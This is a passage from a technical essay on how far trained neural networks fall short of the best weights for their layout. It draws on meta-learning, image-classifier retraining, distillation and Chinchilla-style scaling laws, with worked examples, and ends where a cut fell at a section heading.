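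probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

This gives 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after one head, and 11/12 after ten heads in a row.

The best prediction depends on which coins are possible. Suppose there are only two, equally common, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.8. One head raises the probability that we have the second coin from 0.5 to 0.8, so the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row it is almost exactly 0.8, and it can never go higher.

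Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training should lead a network to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Every training episode uses a newly drawn coin, and the loss is −ln(probability given to the actual outcome). The coin's bias is not part of the network's input, so the network can only reduce its average loss by using the earlier tosses. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible average loss. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts to each new coin through its memory. Training across many small tasks in this way is called *meta-learning*.

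For the argument to hold, the layout must be able to produce the Bayes-optimal predictions, which requires enough memory. There must also be enough episodes, and training must reach the minimum of the loss. The argument identifies the predictions that training should reach, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches them, which is what we want to find out.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal memory, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. An ideal predictor only needs to remember how many heads and tails have come up. For sequences of up to ten tosses, there are 66 possible pairs of counts, compared with 2,047 possible histories. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the grid of counts. They compared the two grids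 by eye, for one task.

### Fourteen tasks compared with calculated solutions

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test, with fourteen tasks of 20 steps each. In ten, the network had to predict coin tosses, rolls of a three-sided die, or random numbers from a normal or exponential distribution. The other four were *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payoffs.

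Bandits are harder because the agent's choices determine what it learns. Suppose one lever pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability, all values being equally likely. With one pull left, the known lever is better, since the unknown one pays 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, the agent should try the unknown lever first. If it pays, the estimate for it rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If it doesn't, the agent switches to the known lever. The expected total is

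0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108,

which is slightly more than the 1.10 from pulling the known lever twice.

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs ten times on each task, with layers 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits. For the prediction tasks, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the Bayes-optimal ones using the KL divergence, whose average equals the network's expected excess loss. For the bandits, they compared average rewards. On all fourteen tasks, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the reference agents. Separate training runs behaved differently at first but converged on the same solution.

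For the ten prediction tasks, this is strong evidence that the shortfall was close to zero. The evidence for the bandits is slightly weaker, because the reference agent may itself have been slightly worse than optimal. It used *Gittins indices*, which give each lever a number based on its own record, and pulled the lever with the higher number. This strategy is proven optimal when play goes on forever and later rewards count for less, but these episodes stopped after 20 pulls.

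Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks computed their answers in the same way as the Bayes-optimal agent. They learned mappings between the two agents' memory states, in both directions, and checked whether the mapped states still led to the right outputs. Mapping the network's states to the Bayes-optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse often didn't. They suspect that the networks stored more than they needed. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although the right predictions are the same after both. Nothing in the training penalised this, and it doesn't lower the agent's value if the memory would otherwise go unused. It might lower the value on a machine where the program could use that memory for something else.

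### What a limited memory does to the comparison

Mikulik and colleagues trained some networks that had no memory and received only a fixed number of recent observations. Short windows greatly reduced performance. A window as long as the whole episode almost restored it on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's. Missing information can't explain that gap, since these networks received the whole history. Either the layout couldn't compute the right answer or training didn't find the weights for it, and the comparison with the LSTM doesn't show which.

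With a very short window, we can work out the best program for the limited machine too. Suppose a predictor receives only the latest toss of our first coin. Its best program gives a repeat of that toss a probability of 2/3 and has an expected loss of 0.637. By the twentieth toss, the unrestricted Bayes-optimal predictor has an expected loss of 0.523.

| Predictor for the twentieth toss | Expected loss | Gap from the ideal | Shortfall on its own machine |
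| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses all 19 earlier tosses | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses one toss, gives a repeat 2/3 | 0.637 | 0.114 | 0 |
| Uses one toss, always gives 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.170 | 0.057 |

The second predictor is a crude rule of thumb that ignores how often heads has come up, but it is bounded-optimal for a machine with room for one toss. Only the third predictor could have done better with the information it had. Comparing the third predictor with the unrestricted ideal would overestimate its shortfall by a factor of three.

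The usual Bayes-optimal agent maximises average reward and ignores risk, so it can be an inappropriate reference when the designer's score penalises risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) suggests that a score might do this in safety-critical situations, and reports changes to training that produce agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. Under such a score, an agent that perfectly matches the usual reference could have a positive shortfall.

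### Data from random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on much more varied data. One of their data sources, for which the best predictor is still known, produces sequences of bits in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier ones. For example, the next bit after a 0 might be 1 with probability 0.9, while after a 1 the probability might also depend on the bit before that. Each sequence has its own rules, which the predictor must infer as it reads the bits. An algorithm called *Context Tree Weighting* calculates the Bayes-optimal predictions by averaging over all the possible sets of rules.

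Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, and tested them on 6,000 new sequences of the same length. The largest transformer matched Context Tree Weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. Smaller networks did worse, either because their architectures were too weak or because training missed good weights, and we can't tell which from this comparison. A network with an added memory tape also performed poorly, and they suspect that it never learned to use the tape during training.

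Their most ambitious source was a generator of random computer programs. The ideal predictor here is *Solomonoff induction*, which weights every program whose output begins with the sequence so far by 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. If a 3-bit program and a 10-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one counts 128 times as much in the next prediction.

No computer can carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs, some of them never stop, and there's no general way to tell which. Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols, but calculating the ideal predictor would still have required too much computation, so they used an upper bound on its loss. To get the bound, they removed the instructions that had no effect from the program that had generated each sequence, then calculated the loss from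 the probability of the shortened program. The ideal predictor includes that program in its average, so its loss can't be higher than the bound.

All the networks beat the bound, and larger ones beat it by more. The random-program experiment shows that the networks learned a lot, but it can't show that they came close to the best possible predictions, because the bound may be higher than the ideal predictor's loss. Suppose the shortened program gives a bound of 12 bits for some sequence, but an 8-bit program that nobody has noticed also produces it. The ideal predictor then has a loss of at most 8 bits, so a network with a loss of 10 bits beats the bound but falls at least 2 bits short of the ideal.

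*Solomonoff induction* (2026) criticizes the use of this ideal as a theoretical goal for machine learning, and argues that no learning method is truly universal. Here, the weights 2^(−L) are one choice of task environment. They also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that random programs don't necessarily resemble the tasks that people care about.

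### Regression from examples in the prompt

The experiments so far compared networks with one ideal predictor at a time. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared the same transformers with two. Each task has eight hidden numbers. The transformer receives up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a target. To produce the target, each input is multiplied by its corresponding hidden number, the results are added up, and some noise is added. The transformer has to predict each target from that example's inputs and the earlier examples. People call this *in-context learning* because the network learns the task from the examples it is given, without any change to its weights.

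The hidden numbers came from a fixed collection of M training tasks, which the researchers had drawn from a normal distribution. The best predictor for these tasks averages all the tasks in the collection, giving the most weight to those that best fit the examples so far. The best predictor for *new* tasks from the same distribution is *ridge regression*, which estimates the hidden numbers by fitting the examples with a penalty on large values.

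To see the difference, suppose there is only one hidden number, the noise has a variance of 0.25, as in the experiment, and the first example has input 1 and target 1.5. Ridge regression estimates the hidden number as 1.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.2. If the training collection contains only the tasks 1 and −1, the other predictor gives practically all the weight to task 1 and estimates 1.0. With more examples, the ridge estimate can get close to any number, but the other estimate always stays between −1 and 1.

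The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. Its behaviour depended on the size of the collection:

| Training tasks | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 64 | Close to the best possible | Much higher than ridge regression |
| About 1,000 | Higher than the best possible | Lower than the training-task predictor, higher than ridge regression |
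| About 33,000 | Close to ridge regression | Close to ridge regression, the best possible |

With up to about 64 tasks, the network came close to the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. With more tasks, it no longer reached that loss, and it did better on new tasks than the predictor that training was supposed to produce.

The effect of more training depended on the number of training tasks. With roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, more training moved the network towards the best predictor for those tasks. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it moved the network towards ridge regression instead. Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size. In a smaller network the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long didn't change it.

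We don't know whether the networks with large collections had a positive shortfall on their training tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that solutions with a lower training loss exist, but they mean a formula, and bounded optimality only counts solutions that this layout can compute with some setting of its weights. A collection of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 hidden numbers, which might fit into the network's roughly 1.6 million weights. But the ideal predictor also has to score all 32,768 tasks against the examples, and nobody has shown that eight layers of this width can do that.

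The evidence on capacity is mixed. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, which suggests that a lack of capacity keeps small networks from using the training-task solution. Making the main network wider had no such effect. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network stores the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred the tasks in the ideal predictor by the amount that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better on the new tasks. Imprecise storage alone therefore doesn't explain its behaviour. Some preference for the simpler solution probably comes from the training itself, but this doesn't show how much lower the training loss could have been.

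If the task environment consists of all tasks from the normal distribution, ridge regression is the best possible predictor. A network that matches it has no shortfall, even though it trained on only 33,000 of the infinitely many tasks.

### Predicting which solution a network adopts

*Rational analysis* is a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under some limit on the learner. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues applied it to transformers trained on a limited collection of tasks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They used the regression problem, a classification problem, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws.

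In each setting they calculated two predictors. The *memorising* predictor assumes that every task comes from the training collection, like our predictor for two known coins. The *generalising* predictor assumes that the task could be any from the wider distribution, like the formula for a coin of any bias. The transformers mostly behaved like one or the other, and tended to generalise when the collection had more tasks. With medium-sized collections, they generalised early in training and memorised later.

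Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. In a much simplified version with invented numbers, let a predictor's total penalty be its loss per sequence times the number of training sequences, plus a fixed penalty for its complexity.

| Predictor | Loss per sequence | Complexity cost |
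| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalising | 0.60 | 100 |
| Memorising 100 tasks | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Memorising 200 tasks | 0.55 | 2,000 |

Early in training, the generalising predictor is the better choice because it is simpler. With 100 tasks, the memorising predictor becomes the better choice after 900 / 0.10 = 9,000 sequences. With 200 tasks, this takes 1,900 / 0.05 = 38,000 sequences, because there is more to memorise and less to gain from it. Doubling the number of tasks therefore more than quadruples the time to switch. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that this time rises more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which they present as a new prediction of their theory.

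The full model has three adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted them to the behaviour of transformers in some training conditions and then predicted behaviour in others, without using the networks' weights. The predictions were very accurate. This is a real but limited test, because earlier studies had already found the effect of task diversity and the switch from generalising to memorising, and the researchers built the theory with these findings in mind.

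The theory's good fit does not show that the networks were bounded-optimal. The theory penalises complexity, whereas bounded optimality only limits what the machine can run. If two programs both fit on the machine and finish in time, bounded optimality does not favour the simpler one. When a transformer generalises first and memorises later, its final weights show that the layout could always have run a better program for the training tasks, so the early weights had a positive shortfall on those tasks. The theory describes a learner that chooses sensibly given the data so far, which fits the training procedure better than the program it has produced at any one moment.

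Training doesn't always select one of two fixed solutions either. In the experiments in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), learning from the context appeared and then gave way to a strategy that used both the context and information stored in the weights. The two strategies also helped each other develop. A model in which strategies only compete on fit and complexity would not account for this.

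### Chess positions with exact and estimated values

Chess is a harder problem, but computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces. A network that picked a best move in all of these positions would have no shortfall on them. If it chose wrongly in 3% of them, its shortfall in accuracy would be at most 0.03, and could be zero if the layout can't do better in the time allowed.

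Exact values aren't known for chess positions with more pieces, so researchers rely on a strong engine. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) uses chess as a case study of planning done during training, which lets the finished network choose a move without searching ahead. An engine is an awkward standard for such a network because it may examine millions of positions before it moves, while the network makes a single pass. A gap in playing strength may therefore only reflect the difference in computation. Engines also make mistakes, and a network that always agreed with one would repeat them, even though another set of weights might avoid them.

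### Why these tasks are favourable cases

Researchers choose these tasks because they can calculate the best answer, and this probably also makes the tasks easier to learn. For example, the whole history of a coin's flips reduces to two counts, heads and tails. The parity task from the previous section also has an exact answer, and a small network can compute it, but gradient descent can stay at 50% accuracy for longer than anyone could wait. A different selection of solvable tasks would therefore have given much less encouraging results. Mikulik and colleagues state that their result applies when the network can represent the optimal solution and training converges to it, and that one or both conditions may fail on more complex tasks.

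The experimenters could also generate as many training sequences as they wanted from a distribution they had written down. This leaves little room for estimation error, which matters a great deal when a network learns from a fixed collection of text. Nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary language, so nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction for the next word.

A predictor that closely matches the ideal one on average can still make large errors in rare cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, construct a predictor that copies the ideal one except after one rare opening, when it temporarily assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two possible next symbols. If one sequence in a thousand begins this way and the fault lasts for ten symbols, it adds at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 bits to the average loss per sequence. But in a task that always begins with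 that opening and then continues in a fixed way, the predictor guesses for ten symbols in a row. Li and Teng prove that, for a given gap in average loss, the extra prediction error in a single task can grow in inverse proportion to how often that task occurs in training. A test on a few thousand random sequences would include only a few with the rare opening, and their effect on the average would be easy to mistake for noise.

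## Comparisons between weights for the same network

When nobody knows the best possible score, as with photographs or ordinary text, one can still compare a network's weights with better ones found later. If the layout, the test distribution and the scoring method stay the same, the improvement is a lower bound on the older weights' shortfall. For example, if a network gets 76% of images right and new weights for the same layout get 80%, the old weights fell short by at least 4 percentage points. If the best possible weights for that layout would get 90%, the full shortfall was 14 points.

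Unless the machine is the training cluster, it doesn't matter how anyone found the better weights, whether through longer training, extra data or working them out by hand.

The comparison can only show that weights aren't the best. If a search finds nothing better, better weights may still exist, because the search may have been poor.

### Old image classifiers with new weights

ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015 with about 26 million weights. It is usually trained and tested on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 test photographs. The weights that come with PyTorch, a software library, get 76.1% of the test photographs right. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, trained the same network with a newer recipe and reached 80.4%.

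That figure comes from one run, tested on photographs cropped slightly differently from usual. With the usual cropping, ten runs of the new recipe averaged 80.2%, so the PyTorch weights fall short by at least 4.1 points. The random choice of 50,000 test photographs typically shifts an accuracy like this by only about 0.2 points. Wightman and colleagues also tested three versions of their recipe on a separate set of 10,000 photographs. The three ranked in the same order as on the original test set, which makes it less likely that the recipe merely suits that set.

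The new recipe goes through the training photographs 600 times instead of 90, blends pairs of photographs, and treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question. Its shortest version still reaches 78.1% with 100 passes over smaller images, which should take a little over half the arithmetic of the old training, so longer training isn't the only reason the recipe works.

Other teams have had similar results. PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* describes a different recipe that took ResNet-50 to 80.9%, and *Revisiting ResNets* reports that better training alone raised a ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%. Hugging Face's *MobileNet Baselines* gives results for two smaller classifiers, retrained without extra data or help from a larger network.

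| Network | Earlier weights | Later weights | Shortfall of the earlier weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.2% | At least 4.1 points |
| MobileNet-V1 | 70.9% | 75.4% | At least 4.5 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.7% | 78.6% | At least 1.9 points |

Shortfalls of this size can distort comparisons between layouts. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, an image transformer with about as many weights. ResNet-50 scored higher with the recipe they had tuned for ResNet-50 (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S scored higher with the recipe they had tuned for DeiT-S (80.4% to 79.2%). The result of such a comparison depends partly on which network has the smaller shortfall under the chosen recipe.

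### Small networks that imitate larger ones

In *distillation*, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student gets more information from each example than it would in ordinary training. For the last word of "the cat sat on the mat", ordinary training only rewards a high probability for "mat", while in distillation the student might learn to match a teacher's probabilities of 0.4 for "mat", 0.2 for "floor" and 0.1 for "sofa".

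Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, trained a ResNet-50 to imitate a network that needs about ten times as much computation to run. On four smaller photo datasets, the student eventually matched its teacher. The same architecture did much worse when trained on the original labels, which a lack of capacity can't explain.

On ImageNet, their student reached 82.8% after 9,600 passes. The student differs slightly from the network in the table because it rescales values between its layers in another way. It scored 4.4 points higher than an earlier ResNet-50 from the same modified family. The teacher had also learned from a larger collection of photographs, which would make it unfair to compare the two training methods but doesn't affect the conclusion about the earlier weights.

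For language models, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when imitation is the better method. They used students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Imitation is more efficient than ordinary training under two conditions:

- The student's training compute or number of tokens is below a threshold that depends on its size.
- A teacher already exists, or will be useful for more than training one student.

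Above the threshold, ordinary training matches imitation. So when an imitating student does better, the ordinarily trained weights were worse than they could have been with that amount of data, but more data could have closed the gap. The second condition matters if the machine is the training cluster, because ordinary training gives the lower loss when the budget must also cover a teacher that serves only one student.

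Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse. A student that imitates an excellent teacher can therefore still be far from the best weights for its own layout.

When data is scarce, imitation can help a lot. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained language models repeatedly on 200 million tokens. The usual training settings led to overfitting, and the largest networks did best with a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual. A formula fitted to these better-tuned runs gives a loss of about 3.60 nats per token for a network with 300 million weights and 3.43 for an infinitely large one. A 300-million-weight student that imitated a group of eight networks got below 3.43, so even the well-tuned weights fell short of the best ones for that layout by roughly 0.17 nats or more.

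Some improvement was possible without the group of eight. When a single 300-million-weight network taught a new network with the same layout, the student reached a lower loss than its teacher.

### Training past the compute-optimal amount of data

Each set of weights saved during a training run is another program for the same layout. If the loss on new text is still falling when training stops, the weights saved earlier had a shortfall. The final weights probably have one too, since more training would likely lower the loss further.

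Compute-optimal training, which picks the network size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, uses about 20 tokens per weight. Developers who want a model that takes little compute to run use many more, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* puts current practice at around 2,000 tokens per weight. For a network with a billion weights, this means training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 20 billion, which takes about a hundred times the training compute but leaves the compute per token when running the network unchanged.

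In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their training runs, the loss of a network of fixed size keeps falling as the number of training tokens grows, though more and more slowly. Compute-optimal weights therefore aren't bounded-optimal for their layout. They result from a sensible decision to use the available compute on a larger layout instead of perfecting a smaller one.

### Models of the same size but different generations

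Newer language models often beat older ones of the same size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a ratio they call *capability density*:

density = number of weights a reference model would need for the same score / actual number of weights.

A model with 4 billion weights that scores as well as a 12-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 openly available models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1, released in February 2024, matched or beat the four-month-older Mistral-7B while having about 35% as many weights.

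These comparisons keep the size roughly fixed but not the layout, so they don't show how much better the old layouts could have done. If the machine is a chip with room for a certain number of weights, and the scores are genuine, they suggest that the older models fell short of what the chip could do on the benchmarks.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase largely to more and better training data. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Tsinghua University, where several of the researchers work, also credits changes in architecture and training algorithms. The study doesn't measure these contributions separately. Training an old architecture on the new data would help separate them.

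Benchmark leakage may also account for some of the increase. Xiao and colleagues warn that many developers train their models on practice material that may resemble the test questions, and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks. They left out models with separate instruction training for this reason, but that doesn't remove questions mixed into the main training data.

The density figures can also make a small improvement look large. The reference models vary in size, but all are trained on 1 trillion tokens. Suppose their loss is 0.3 + 0.4/√N, where N is the number of weights in billions and the 0.3 comes from the limited data. A 4-billion-weight model with a loss of 0.50 then has a density of 1. If more data lowers its loss to 0.40, its density is 4, and at 0.35 it is 16. At 0.30, no reference model could match it, however large. So even when density rises sixteenfold, the older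 weights could have been only modestly worse than the new ones.

Newer models also don't seem to know more facts than older ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released since September 2023. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was about 1.6 points a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper accepts that density on reasoning benchmarks has increased, but argues that facts take up a certain amount of space however well one trains the network. If so, older models already stored nearly as many facts as they could, but old and new training methods may instead waste the same share of the space.

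### Weights set by hand

Someone who knows a good algorithm can sometimes write it directly into a network's weights, as with the compiled programs described earlier. In AdderBoard, a public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The transformer must produce the answer one digit at a time, get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and do the arithmetic itself rather than leave it to the surrounding code.

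In April 2026, the smallest entry with hand-set weights had 10 adjustable numbers, and the smallest trained entry on the list had 62. Both got every test sum right. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) reports a trained adder with 57 adjustable numbers and calls the difference in size between hand-set and trained adders the "discoverability gap".

The hand-set entries are smaller but no more accurate, since both networks score 100% on the test sums. The two networks also have different layouts. The designer of a hand-set entry can build the layout around a known algorithm, and the contest doesn't count some fixed parts toward the entry's size, such as the usual way of marking each digit's position. A strict test would train the 10-number layout from random starting weights and measure how far its accuracy fell below 100%.

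Zarechnev also describes failures that come closer to the same-network test. With 75 adjustable numbers, only about one training run in ten learned to add. The successful runs show that the layout can add with the right weights, so the failed runs missed better weights that were available.

The main difficulty was probably long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. A pair of digits passes on a carry without creating one only if the digits add to 9, which happens one time in ten. Each extra step in a chain therefore makes it ten times rarer in random sums. Zarechnev made sums with long chains much more common early in training and gradually reduced their share. With this change, all three runs of a 74-number version learned to add. Three runs is a small sample, but the result shows how training on a different distribution can produce better weights for the original distribution.

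### What pruning shows

*Pruning* means removing weights from a trained network, usually those that seem to matter least. If the network works just as well afterwards, the removed weights weren't contributing to its score. Setting them to zero instead leaves the layout unchanged and gives another program with the same value.

The spare capacity implies a shortfall only if using it could have raised the score. In one of Zarechnev's adders, a row of weights was almost zero after training. Removing such a row saved three numbers, and a model without it still added perfectly. The larger network had unused capacity but no shortfall in accuracy, since no use of those weights could have improved on a perfect score.

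Suppose a language model's loss stays at 2.05 after an engineer removes 30% of its weights. This alone doesn't show a shortfall, because the rest of the layout might limit the model. If the engineer puts the weights back, retrains them and reaches 2.02, the original weights fell short by at least 0.03. A smaller network with the same answers could also have a higher value if the score rewards speed or the chip needs the memory for something else.

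Pruning a language model doesn't usually seem to leave a more efficient program. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from, and only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. The removed weights may have been useful, but Xiao and colleagues suspect instead that the smaller models weren't trained enough after compression.

### When separate runs agree

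Training the same network several times often gives nearly the same result, which might suggest that every run came close to the best weights. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the photographs. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a mean of 79.72%.

The hundred runs used the 300-pass version of the recipe. The 600-pass version averaged 80.24% over ten runs, higher than the best of the hundred. The hundred runs agreed closely because they shared the same data, loss and length of training, so any error from those choices affected all of them. Repeating the runs measures how much results vary by chance within one recipe, which can be much less than their distance from the best weights.

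The same thing happened with the language models trained on 200 million tokens. The estimated limit of the loss for ever larger networks varied by at most 0.02 nats across three seeds, yet the small student that imitated eight networks had a loss below that limit. Parity is a more extreme case, because all the runs can be near 50% accuracy early in training even though 100% is possible.

Agreement between runs would be better evidence if the runs used very different methods, because they would be less likely to share the same error. Different methods haven't agreed for ResNet-50, whose published accuracies already ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% before Wightman and colleagues' work. Even in the coin-prediction experiments, the evidence that the networks were nearly optimal came from the calculated solution rather than from agreement between runs.

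## Scaling measurements: what compute-optimal training optimises

Scaling measurements estimate how much lower a network's loss could be with better weights, without having to find those weights as retraining does. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the losses, and extrapolate to longer training than anyone has tried. Developers use the same formula to choose how large a network to train on a given compute budget. If the formula is right, the network it recommends reaches the lowest loss possible on that budget, but that loss is still well above what the network's best weights would give.

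### Fitting one formula to many networks

The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and L the loss in nats per token. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses. A/N^α is the *size term*, which shrinks as the network grows, and B/D^β is the *data term*, which shrinks as training continues on new text. E is the loss that would remain if both N and D grew without limit.

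Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, and about two thirds of it goes on computing the slopes.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as weights, data and compute increased. They concluded that the number of weights, N, should grow in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of training tokens, D, in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the compute used for training. By this rule, ten times the compute calls for 5.4 times the weights and 1.9 times the tokens. Developers followed similar proportions. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per weight.

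Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using over 400 networks of up to 16 billion weights. In one of their three methods, they trained networks of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest networks had too few weights and the largest were trained on too little text. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate.

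Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to step sizes. Training usually works best if the steps shrink towards the end of the run, but Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same length. A long run measured partway through still has large steps, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to stop there. This made short training look worse than it was.

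To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as training Gopher, an older model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts.

Their third method was to fit the formula itself, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although the other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. Leaving out five runs with very little text per weight, the corrected formula is

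L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which implies about 20 tokens per weight, in line with the other two methods.

The advice has since held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the inputs to the calculation and found the advice robust. Small errors still matter at large scale. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight was consistent with their fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the fixed-budget method, which locates the lowest loss at each budget by fitting a parabola to the losses.

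### The best size for a fixed budget

With C fixed, making the network 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by about α% of its value, and the data term rises by about β% of its value. At the best size these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Calculus gives the same condition. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the slope with respect to N to zero gives

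−α × A/N^(α+1) + β × B/(N × D^β) = 0,

and multiplying by N gives the balance above. Solving for N,

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

Gopher's training budget was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. With the corrected constants, the first factor is 0.12 and the exponent of C/6 is 0.513, so the best network for this budget has about 72 billion weights and trains on 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 per weight. This is an extrapolation, since the largest reconstructed run had 16 billion weights and the longest used 318 billion tokens, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes.

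| Network | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Calculated optimum | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |

Gopher's size term is smaller, so its best weights would have a lower loss than Chinchilla's. Gopher still has the higher loss because its training ended much further from its best weights than Chinchilla's did.

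### How far the optimum is from the best weights

The balance condition can also be written as

B/D^β = (α/β) × A/N^α.

Since α and β are nearly equal, the data term at the optimum is about as large as the size term. With the corrected constants, it is 95% as large at any compute budget, so it makes up about 49% of the loss above E.

Hoffmann and colleagues define the data term as the gap between the trained network and the best transformer with N weights. This gap combines estimation and optimisation error, so if the layout is the machine, it is how far the network falls short of the machine's best program. The compute-optimal network in our example therefore falls short by about 0.077 nats per token, and the best weights for its layout would typically give the correct next token about 8% more probability.

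Training on ten times as many tokens would cut the data term to 0.033, and a hundred times as many would cut it to 0.014. Developers who train far past the compute-optimal point benefit partly from this reduction. But with ten times the compute, dividing the larger budget between size and data gives a lower predicted loss (1.921) than training the same layout for ten times as long (1.931).

A larger budget also reduces the shortfall at the optimum, but slowly. Both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−0.178), so ten times the compute reduces them by a third, and halving them takes about 49 times the compute.

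The fitted data term probably underestimates the shortfall from the best possible weights. Hoffmann and colleagues define the term relative to those weights, but the fit uses only networks trained by gradient descent, so it can estimate only the loss that such training would approach with unlimited text. If training always settled on somewhat worse weights than the best, the extra loss wouldn't shrink as D grew, so it would be included in the size term or in E. For example, in a parity task that gradient descent never solves, the data term could be zero while the shortfall was as large as possible. If the formula is otherwise right, the data term is therefore a lower bound on the shortfall.

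In the experiments of *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), the loss kept falling far beyond the usual number of tokens per weight, but more slowly than the formula predicted. No single set of constants fitted the long runs of both the smaller and the larger networks well. The weights at the usual stopping point were therefore not the best these networks could reach, but the formula may exaggerate how quickly more training would improve them.

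### When the text runs out

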